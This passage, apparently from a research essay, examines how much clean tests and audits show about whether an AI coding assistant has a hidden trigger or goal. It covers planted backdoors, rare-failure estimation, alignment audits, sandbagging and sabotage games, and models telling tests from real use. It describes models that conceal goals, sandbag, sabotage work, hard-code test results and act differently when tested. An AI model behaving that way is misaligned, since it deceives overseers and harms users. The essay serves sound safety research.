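| Belief before the tests | Probability of "never" after a million clean tests | Chance that the next billion uses are clean |
|---|---|---|
| All rates from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1% on zero, the rest spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 1% on zero, the rest spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in a trillion to 1 | 2.1% | 49% |
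| 1% on zero, the rest on one in a billion | 1.001% | 37% |

The tests are the same in every row. In the last two rows, the assistant has a fair chance of completing a billion uses without a vulnerability, although "never" is probably false.

A cautious assessor may be willing to set aside the 1 percent for "never" but not to guess how the other 99 percent is spread across possible failure rates. The assessor can then look for the spread that makes a billion uses without a failure least likely, which puts all 99 percent on a failure rate of about one in 90 million. At that rate, the assistant passes a million tests about 99 percent of the time but has almost no chance of getting through a billion uses. A million clean tests therefore barely change the chance of a billion clean uses, which stays at about 1 percent, the share set aside for "never". A billion clean tests would raise this worst-case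 figure to about 18 percent.

### Carnap, Jeffreys and software that may be perfect

Philosophers of science had the same disagreement about laws of nature. In 1918, C. D. Broad showed that, on Laplace's approach, if a law covers N objects and all n objects examined fit it, the probability that all N fit it is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For the 10^470 possible requests of 100 tokens, after a million clean tests, the probability that every request would pass would be about 10^-464. If the law covers infinitely many objects, the probability is zero.

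Rudolf Carnap reached the same result in *Logical Foundations of Probability* in 1950. In his system, no finite amount of evidence raises the probability of a universal law about an infinite world above zero. He didn't think this mattered much in practice. An engineer who relies on the laws of physics to build a bridge needs to know that they will hold for that bridge, or perhaps for every bridge in a career, but not for every object in the universe. Carnap therefore proposed to measure support for a law by the probability that the next case will fit it, which can be close to 1. Popper agreed that universal laws have zero probability and took this as a reason not to judge theories by their probability.

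The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, who had worked on the problem with Dorothy Wrinch around 1920, thought the starting assumption was wrong. Scientists do become confident in general laws, but Laplace's even spread makes that impossible because it treats every law as almost certainly false before any evidence comes in. Jeffreys therefore gave a simple law some initial probability of being exactly true, as the developer does with the 1 percent, so that evidence could confirm it.

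Judging by the table, Jeffreys and Carnap each seem to have been right about part of the problem. Jeffreys was right that confirming "never" requires some prior probability for it, but the evidence also has to be unlikely if the claim is false. Carnap's measure suits a customer who will send ten requests, but it suits the developer less well because a one in a million chance of failure on the next request is compatible with a thousand failures in a billion requests.

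Engineers encountered this problem in aircraft software, where the usual target for a civil airliner's most critical functions was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing can't show that software meets such a target. Without strong prior knowledge, software that has run for a given time without failure has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failure. Even odds for the next billion hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from proofs, good development practice and earlier products, and concluded that none of it could add enough to show that complex software meets the target.

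Developers of language models can run many tests in parallel, so they can run a million without much difficulty and may be able to afford a billion if the requests are short. But they need more tests as the number of uses grows.

In a 2012 paper, Littlewood and John Rushby applied the prior probability of perfection to systems with two channels, one of which is "possibly perfect". An example is a complicated system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, backed up by a much simpler one. The two together fail only if both fail on the same demand. They multiplied the failure rate of the complicated channel by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it could ever fail. Multiplying the two failure rates instead would be wrong, because a demand that defeats one channel may also be hard for the other. Whether a program is perfect doesn't depend on the demand it receives, so their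 multiplication is valid when both numbers are known. It is also cautious, because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does.

The assistant with a small checker that blocks unproved programs has the same structure. Suppose the assistant writes outside a program's memory once in a million answers, and there is a 1 percent chance that the checker has any fault that could let this through. The probability of a failure on each request is at most

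10^-6 × 0.01 = 10^-8,

or ten failures on average in a billion uses. The average hides two very different cases. There is a 99 percent chance of no such failures at all, and a 1 percent chance of up to about a thousand.

The 1 percent figure must rest on the checker's simplicity and a proof of its correctness, since a million clean runs can't establish it. The assessor is also uncertain about both numbers, and the two uncertainties may be related, for example if the same team wrote the specification for both parts. Littlewood and Rushby treated this possible relationship as the main remaining difficulty. An assessor has little reason to assign a high probability of perfection to an assistant that composes its code freely, so the argument works for the checker but not for the assistant alone.

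### When the tests miss the trigger

All of these calculations assume that the tests and the later uses come from the same distribution. Suppose instead that the assistant inserts a vulnerability only if the project's identifier is one particular string of ten hexadecimal characters. That is a 40-bit trigger, and there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, such strings. If every test uses a random identifier, the chance that a million tests include the trigger is

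10^6 / 2^40 ≈ 9 × 10^-7,

or about one in a million. The tests would almost certainly be clean with or without the trigger, so they leave the developer's prior probability where it was. A developer who thought there was a 10 percent chance that someone had planted such a trigger should still think so after the tests.

A billion ordinary uses would also probably miss it, since there is only about a 0.1 percent chance that any of them would include the string. But an attacker who knows the string can cause a failure with a single request. The failure rate is about one in a trillion on the developer's distribution but 1 on the attacker's, so even an accurate estimate of the first rate doesn't put an upper limit on the second.

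More tests of the same kind hardly help. Trying every identifier at a million tests a day would take about 3,000 years, and each extra bit in the identifier would double the time. Testers who always use the same sample project will never try another identifier, however many tests they run. With the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, no feasible search can find a trigger, even if the searcher chooses every request carefully.

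### Estimating failures before they happen

When a failure is rare but doesn't depend on a secret, researchers have ways to estimate its probability from far fewer samples than counting failures would require. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a small sample will almost always contain no failures, whether their probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

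A failure can be rare because few requests cause it, or because a given request causes it only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the second case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five safety-trained language models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around the safety training. For each request, they took the answer each model produces when it always picks the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 random answers. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

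| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would have missed most of these failures. Some of them may be the judge's errors. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that mistakenly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark about 63 percent of requests as having a harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9 percent suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least on its answers, but they could still account for part of the increase.

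To avoid taking 10,000 samples every time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled answers x from a less safe version of the model, and gave each harmful one a weight of

(probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the unsafe version).

The average of these weights, counting safe answers as zero, estimates how often the original model gives a harmful answer. For example, suppose the only harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model and one half under the unsafe version. It will appear about 250 times in 500 samples from the unsafe version, each time with a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would probably have produced no harmful answers.

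The unsafe version has to resemble the original, or a few answers with huge weights will dominate the average. Angell and colleagues made it by steering the model's internal activations towards those typical of unsafe answers. They then moved it back towards the original by mixing the two models' probabilities, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the method matched estimates from repeated sampling. But they could check it only against 10,000 ordinary samples, and they left out requests on which those samples contained no failure. The evidence is therefore good for probabilities around one in 10,000 and much weaker for the tiny ones it also estimates.

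They also found that small changes in wording matter a great deal. They had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for one paraphrase it was 19 percent. A clean result on one wording is therefore poor evidence about its paraphrases.

Pernice and Aranguri, in the 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also started from a less safe version of a model, but used models in between that version and the original. They took Qwen 3 4B and a copy stripped of the internal feature that makes the model refuse requests. They then mixed the scores that the two models give each possible next token, producing a series of models ranging from the unsafe copy (α = 0) to the original (α = 1). In their examples, the logarithm of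 the compliance rate (the share of answers that comply with a harmful request) fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. If compliance is 10 percent at α = 0.6, 1 percent at 0.7 and 0.1 percent at 0.8, extending the line to α = 1 predicts a rate of one in 100,000 for the original.

The test used harmful prompts with which the original model had not complied in 100 attempts. The method had to separate the prompts with which the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts from those with which it never did. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. But the test measures only whether the method ranks prompts correctly, so the result doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate. A method that underestimated every failure rate by a factor of ten would score just as well.

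Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere, and that the method needs a second model in which the failure is common. The method also can't support a literal "never". A straight line on a logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so the method gives every prompt a positive failure rate.

### From a thousand requests to a hundred thousand

To forecast a product's behaviour, a developer also has to allow for requests that nobody has tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Even if every sampled answer is safe, this probability is higher for some requests than for others, and the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases.

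Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that −log Q(n) often falls as a power of n. Suppose, for illustration, that −log Q(n) halves each time n grows tenfold, and that Q(100) is e^-20, or about two in a billion. Then Q(1,000) is e^-10, or about one in 22,000, so a test with a thousand requests will probably be clean. But Q(100,000) is e^-2.5, or about 8 percent, so a deployment with 100,000 requests should include a request that fails about one in twelve times it is sent.

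Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest values in a test set. In their main experiments, a Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to give a particular harmful answer to each request. They then used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. Across all settings, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86 percent of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error over all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test values.

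Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating any answers, but harmful instructions can take many other forms. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword, and the forecasts remained accurate. Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates and found that they could use part of their collection of paraphrases to predict the highest risks in the rest. They divided the collection at random, so versions of the same question probably ended up in both parts, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new questions.

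Forecasting from a million tests to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a thousand, about as far as the forecasts in these experiments reached. But Jones and colleagues could not check a forecast for a billion requests, and they did not study deployments whose requests differ in kind from the tests. The method also assumes that the test results contain some sign of the failure. An assistant with a 40-bit trigger may have an elicitation probability near zero for every request without the trigger string and near 1 for every request with it. The ten highest test values would then lie on a smooth line unrelated to the trigger.

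### Searching for the input, or doing without it

Wu and Hilton studied failures that depend only on the input, such as those set off by a trigger. They tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a small language model produce a particular token, when the model always outputs its most likely next token. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

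Two of the methods used importance sampling, choosing inputs that make the target token more likely and using weights to correct for that choice. Two others did not search for inputs that produce the token. The better of these recorded the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

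Importance sampling gave the better estimates. But some methods often returned zero, which Wu and Hilton's measure of error couldn't handle, so they first used the known probabilities to adjust each method's results. An auditor who doesn't know the true probability can't do this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no successful input and returned zero. Taking such a zero as evidence for "never" would be the same mistake as taking a clean test as evidence for it.

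Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that approaches the rare event in steps. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten survives each step, nine steps are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating may be the better error for testing a safety claim, although it would also cast doubt on some safe models.

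All these models are tiny, and the "failure" is a single token. Wu and Hilton noted that a developer who feared one token could filter it out. Their results still show that estimating a probability and finding an example are different tasks. For example, they described a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but someone who understands the program can treat the code as random and estimate the probability as 2^-256.

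### Estimating risk from the model's structure

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that wants to make such estimates for AI systems in general. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out the aim with an imaginary engineering assistant and a detector that recognises catastrophic suggestions. Testers may never find a request that sets off the detector. But suppose it responds only when 20 measurements of a suggestion are all too large, and an analyst finds a feature in the assistant that makes each one large 1 percent of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

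(1/100)^20 = 10^-40.

No amount of sampling could reveal a probability this small. But that estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the features activate independently. If the same requests activated all 20, the probability would be 1 in 100.

The Alignment Research Center thinks an estimate of a system's probability of catastrophe can be useful without being very accurate. A catastrophic plan is complicated, so a harmless system is extremely unlikely to suggest one by accident. A system that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it will occasionally misjudge the situation. Even if that happens too rarely for testers to see, its probability of catastrophe would be much higher than the harmless system's, and an estimator would only need to detect that difference.

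The simplest way to make such an estimate is to start with a description of the inputs and work out how each layer of the network changes it. This method can miss relationships between parts of the network. In the Center's example, the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes the result on together with x. The second layer calculates h(x) again and checks that the two results agree. They always do, but an estimator that doesn't keep track of where the first result came from treats them as independent coin tosses and predicts that they agree half the time.

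Another of its examples concerns "never" directly. Suppose a function has N possible inputs. With 50 percent probability it has no bad input, and otherwise it has exactly one, but nobody can feasibly tell which. A reasonable estimate of its failure rate is therefore 1/(2N), although the true rate is either 0 or 1/N. So even a good estimator may show that the risk of failure is tiny without showing whether the function ever fails.

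The clearest success so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. Its method tracks the averages of the activations at each layer, how they vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. It does this without running any inputs through the network.

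One test measured how well a method estimates the probability that a network's output exceeds a high threshold, using networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The method used about as much computing power as 5,695 ordinary samples, which would give little information about probabilities far below one in 5,695. Its typical error was under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about one in 570,000. It remained better than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

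In deeper random networks, with eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling. Trained networks are harder because their weights have a structure that random weights lack. Wu and colleagues expect an estimator to need information about how training produced the weights. A developer may have kept that information, but a customer who buys a model from an untrusted supplier probably doesn't have it, and may be the one who most needs to know about a planted trigger.

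Even a perfect estimator would need a distribution of inputs, and one criticism of the programme is that it leaves this choice open. If the coding assistant inserts vulnerabilities only in requests that mention a software library due for release next year, a risk estimate based on last year's requests would be near zero. That would be correct for those requests, but it would miss the risk once users start mentioning the library. The attacker, or the model itself, has an advantage whenever it has information about later requests that the evaluator lacks.

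The Alignment Research Center acknowledges the problem and suggests widening the distribution of requests. An evaluator could add random changes to ordinary requests, or take a process that testers use to invent harmful requests and estimate its chance of success instead of waiting for it to succeed. The widest distribution makes every possible request equally likely, so it includes every trigger. But if the trigger is a particular opening of ten tokens, a random string has about a 10^-47 chance of starting with it, and the result mostly describes how the assistant responds to gibberish. An evaluator would have to distinguish that risk from zero and then decide how likely the trigger is in real use.

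The Center concedes that these measures won't catch every system that hides its intentions. A system might wait for a single future input that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts somebody will eventually solve. The Center hopes the estimate can draw on all the information the system has about the inputs it will receive. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a trained language model.

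## What does an audit that finds no hidden goal show?

A million clean tests may not reduce the suspicion that a model has a planted trigger. In an audit for a hidden goal, auditors instead try to work out what the model is aiming at by talking to it, searching its training data or examining its activations. How strongly a clean audit counts as evidence against a hidden goal depends on how many traces such a goal would leave and how often auditors find one when it exists.

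### One bad answer and one bad aim

One claim about the coding assistant is that no request makes it insert a vulnerability. Another is that it has no hidden goal, meaning an aim it pursues but does not disclose, such as steering customers towards one company's cloud services.

A single failing request makes the first claim false, and that request may have nothing in common with any other. The second claim is about a disposition, which could leave traces in many places. An assistant with this goal would probably recommend the company's libraries in many projects, play down its outages and write programs that are hard to move to a rival. Its training data might contain the material that taught it to do so, and its activations might represent the company even when nobody had mentioned it. An auditor who misses one of these traces can still find the others.

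Suppose an auditor checks for 52 traces of a hidden goal, believes that a goal would leave at least 13 of them, and reports a goal only on finding 13 or more. If there is no goal and no trace, it would take at least 13 mistaken readings to reverse the verdict. The stability measure ρ, the number of traces checked divided by the number of mistakes needed, is then 52/13 = 4. For a "never" claim with 52 parts, which a single counterexample reverses, ρ is 52.

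The calculation assumes that a goal would leave 13 traces. Adding this assumption as a premise raises ρ only to 5, but the premise may be far less certain than any single reading. If it has a 10 percent chance of being false, the possible error in the verdict is at least 10 percent, however careful the readings are.

A hidden goal that acts only under rare conditions leaves few traces in behaviour. Suppose an assistant favours one cloud company only when it works on a government tender. It behaves as a clean assistant would on every other request, so an auditor who relies on behaviour has almost the same task as a tester looking for a trigger. The goal may still leave traces in the training data or the activations, although the cryptographic results on undetectable triggers show that it doesn't have to. "No hidden goal" is therefore a more stable claim than "no hidden trigger" when the goal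 would be broad, but it loses that advantage as the goal gets narrower.

### Searching for a goal that somebody planted

Researchers measure how often auditors succeed by planting a goal in a model and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the goal.

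Unlike people, who know the answer after the first time, AI agents can play the same game repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigated the Marks model by chatting with it, searching its training data and using tools that interpret activations. The agent found the goal in 13 percent of runs. In the others, it often failed because it held on to an early idea for too long. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent.

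That gain is smaller than it looks. If the runs failed independently, four agents would have a 43 percent chance of at least one success. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling did not always pick the right answer. Anthropic also developed and tested the agents on the same model, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

Winning depended on searching the training data and using interpretability tools. A customer who buys access to a model usually can't do either. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the need for the training data. They trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description, and rewarded the pair for accurate rebuilding. Auditing agents that could read these descriptions found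 the root cause of the Marks model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026), a commentary on the work, gives their success rate as 12 to 15 percent, four to five times that of the baselines. The descriptions often get details wrong, so an auditor has to look for recurring themes and check them by other means. The method also requires access to the model's activations.

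Auditing for one planted goal can't show how well auditing works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others are narrower, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. In each run, an investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote up to about 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the model's behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was correct. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

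With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. With this tool, a second model writes many varied openings, the audited model continues them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant, and the agent receives the results. Tools that read or change activations did worse overall than the best tools of this kind. One activation tool, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3 percent. It led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

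The averages combine very different results for different models. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of investigations of the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent of the hardest, although the groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained the models. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

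One of the behaviours comes close to the rare-condition case: the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and no tool for reading activations helped. Another tool had the model write the user's side of conversations, and the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This shows that a narrow condition can leave a trace outside the situations where it applies.

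Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an auditing agent can see a trace of a behaviour without understanding it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool highlighted activations related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. If this happens in a real audit, the report will list no problem even though the auditor has the evidence on file.

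### Teaching a model to report on itself

An auditor with more access can train the model to describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of variants of an ordinary model with known planted behaviours, and trained a small add-on that causes each variant to describe its own behaviour. They attached the add-on to models that weren't used to train it. On the 56 AuditBench models, an agent with this tool succeeded 59 percent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53 percent for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for their own best tool, which would cut the lead to about one percentage point. A more recent method, *WaXup* (2026), blends training variants so that the add-on can't just memorise them, and reports that more blending steadily raises the rate at which AuditBench models describe their behaviour.

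On a copy of the Marks model, the add-on brought out 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. Its output never stated the goal behind all 52, which was to score well with the reward model. Even so, an auditor who saw those 16 behaviours would have plenty of reason to reject a clean verdict, despite not knowing the goal and missing the other 36 behaviours. This supports the idea that a broad goal is hard to miss entirely.

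The same tool had some success detecting behaviour with a narrow trigger. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that comply with harmful requests only when the requests are encrypted. A procedure that condensed the add-on's reports into five guesses identified the missing refusals 57.8 percent of the time on average, although the reports didn't mention encryption. These triggers were not designed to be cryptographically undetectable, so the result doesn't contradict the theorems.

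### Audits that could also accuse a clean model

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so an agent isn't penalised for suspecting all of them. Two other games included models without one, with very different results.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team at AISI and its partners prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability on tests, and three were benign. A second team had to tell which was which. It had the models' weights, and in the first phase it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring activations. It was not allowed to train the models.

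The second team judged one of the five models correctly. It flagged one of the two sandbaggers, but it also flagged all three benign models, some of which had harmless quirks that made them look suspicious. It missed the other sandbagger, Cedar, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

For the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. Cedar's scores rose sharply after training on a single correct answer, and the team now identified it as a sandbagger. But the team became less suspicious of Oak, the sandbagger it had caught before. Oak underperformed on only one kind of task, and the team ran out of time to try the new method on that task. The team cleared one benign model and still suspected the other two. Its score rose to two correct verdicts out of five, but it had still caught only one of the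 two sandbaggers.

Later analysis, done when it was known which models were sandbagging, showed that training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved benign models too, so a rise in the score doesn't prove that a model had been holding back. A developer who only wants to measure a model's ability accurately can use the method without settling that question, but an auditor has to settle it to give a verdict.

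Shenoy and colleagues later tried their add-on on the same two sandbaggers. It produced reports of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of the sandbaggers' responses, but also in 15.8 percent of responses from AuditBench models that were not sandbagging. If an auditor initially puts the probability of sandbagging at 10 percent, one such report raises it to about 19 percent, and one response without a report lowers it to about 8 percent. An auditor could learn more from many responses, provided that the rate of false reports is known and doesn't vary much between models.

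*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a shortened form of the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. Three of the five models had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and two were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to reach a verdict, and classified all five correctly.

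The agent alone would have exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It almost always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but left it out of the overall report on two of the models, whose average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Averages are poor at revealing rare failures because a few very bad transcripts hardly change them.

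This is the best result in any of the games, but it came on the easiest task. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and some of them stated their aim in their written reasoning. They also sabotaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to see the sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that the audit would catch an overt saboteur.

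### How much suspicion a clean audit removes

Let π be the probability of a hidden goal before the audit, d the detection rate (the chance that the audit finds a goal if there is one) and f the false-alarm rate (the chance that it flags a model without one). By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | clean audit) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

With π = 10 percent and no false alarms, a clean audit that catches 75 percent of goals lowers the probability to

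0.1 × 0.25 / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 2.7 percent.

If the audit catches only 10 percent of hidden goals, finding none lowers the probability that one exists only to 9.1 percent. The two reports may read the same. The following results use the success rates from the experiments as detection rates.

| Audit | Access | Goals found | Probability of a goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, Marks model | Chat, training data, activations | 13% | 8.8% |
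| Chat-only agent, all AuditBench models | Chat | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Pooled agents, Marks model | Chat, training data, activations | 42% | 6.1% |
| Best AuditBench tool | Chat, continuing plain text | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Agent with the self-report add-on | Weights, and the model before fine-tuning | 59% | 4.4% |

These figures are approximate because the experiments counted correct descriptions of a goal, and a real auditor might raise an alarm without describing the goal correctly. Even so, a clean audit of this kind seems to lower the probability of a hidden goal only modestly. To lower it from 10 percent to 1 percent, an audit has to catch about 91 percent of hidden goals, and to lower it to 0.1 percent, it has to catch about 99 percent.

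A small error in the detection rate barely changes the result. If the true rate is 74 percent instead of 75, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean audit is 2.8 percent instead of 2.7. But the detection rate is often very uncertain. Three successes among four teams suggest 75 percent, yet the usual 95 percent confidence interval for three out of four runs from about 19 to 99 percent. The probability of a hidden goal after a clean audit could then range from 8.2 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Even that interval accounts only for differences between teams, since all four examined the same model.

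False alarms matter too. If auditors catch 75 percent of hidden goals but also flag 30 percent of clean models, a clean audit still lowers the 10 percent suspicion to 3.8 percent. An alarm raises it only to about 22 percent, however, and the developer may start to ignore alarms. If auditors flag clean models more often than models with hidden goals, a clean verdict should increase suspicion. In the second phase of the sandbagging game, auditors caught one of two sandbaggers and flagged two of three benign models. Taken at face value, those rates would raise a 10 percent suspicion to 14 percent after a clean verdict. Five models are far too few to establish such rates, but they show that an audit's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate.

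A second clean audit helps if it would miss hidden goals for different reasons than the first, but it may add little if both would miss the same ones. If each audit catches 75 percent of hidden goals and their misses are independent, two clean audits would reduce a 10 percent probability of a hidden goal to 0.7 percent.

### Planted goals and goals that arise in training

All these detection rates are for goals that researchers chose and installed. A goal that arises by accident in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find, and there is evidence for both.

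Planted goals seem to leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 specially trained models with their versions from before that training. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the training, even when measured on only the first few tokens of random, unrelated text. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, for example, they pointed to words about cooking. An agent that could see such differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents limited to prompting, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

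The marks mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. Ordinary training uses very mixed data, so a goal that arises there may not leave marks that are as easy to read. An auditor also needs an earlier version of the model for the comparison. If the goal arose gradually during the main training, there may be no version that lacks the goal but is otherwise similar.

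Shenoy and colleagues measured a similar effect. When they planted a behaviour after training their add-on, the model described it in 22 to 26 percent of responses, depending on the behaviour. When the model already had the behaviour before they trained the add-on, the rate fell to 8 to 10 percent. Without the add-on the rate was zero, so the method still worked in both cases.

Planted goals may also be harder to find than accidental ones in some ways. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental goal might not be. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models underperformed without needing to reason about it, so nobody could catch them by reading their reasoning. A model that decides to underperform might reveal that decision in its reasoning, but it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which their models could not do.

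Audits have found problems that nobody planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

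*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) started from a real incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An automated auditor received a general description of the misbehaviour at each of four steps and invented situations that might elicit it from another model, GLM 5.2. It elicited the misbehaviour at all four steps, but one step took far more attempts than the others and accounted for most of the cost. A small audit could have found no misbehaviour at that step. The auditor was also told what to look for, and an auditor working before the incident would not have had that information.

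Knowing which behaviour to look for can be a large advantage. An Anthropic agent that builds tests for a described behaviour could distinguish models with that behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs. Another agent, which searched for unspecified problems, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, and a person still had to review its transcripts.

The natural cases don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar problems the audits missed. Researchers know the total only for planted goals, so 59 percent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the detection rate for accidental ones. AuditBench's rates ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 percent when only the training method changed, so a rate measured on one model may not apply to a new one.

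### When the model can tell that it is a test

An audit takes place in situations the auditors create, while the claim "no hidden goal" is about what the model does for its users. If the model can distinguish the two settings and behaves differently in them, a clean audit doesn't show how it behaves with users.

Many models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked whether each came from a test. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best within each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored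 highest overall, so later models may well do better.

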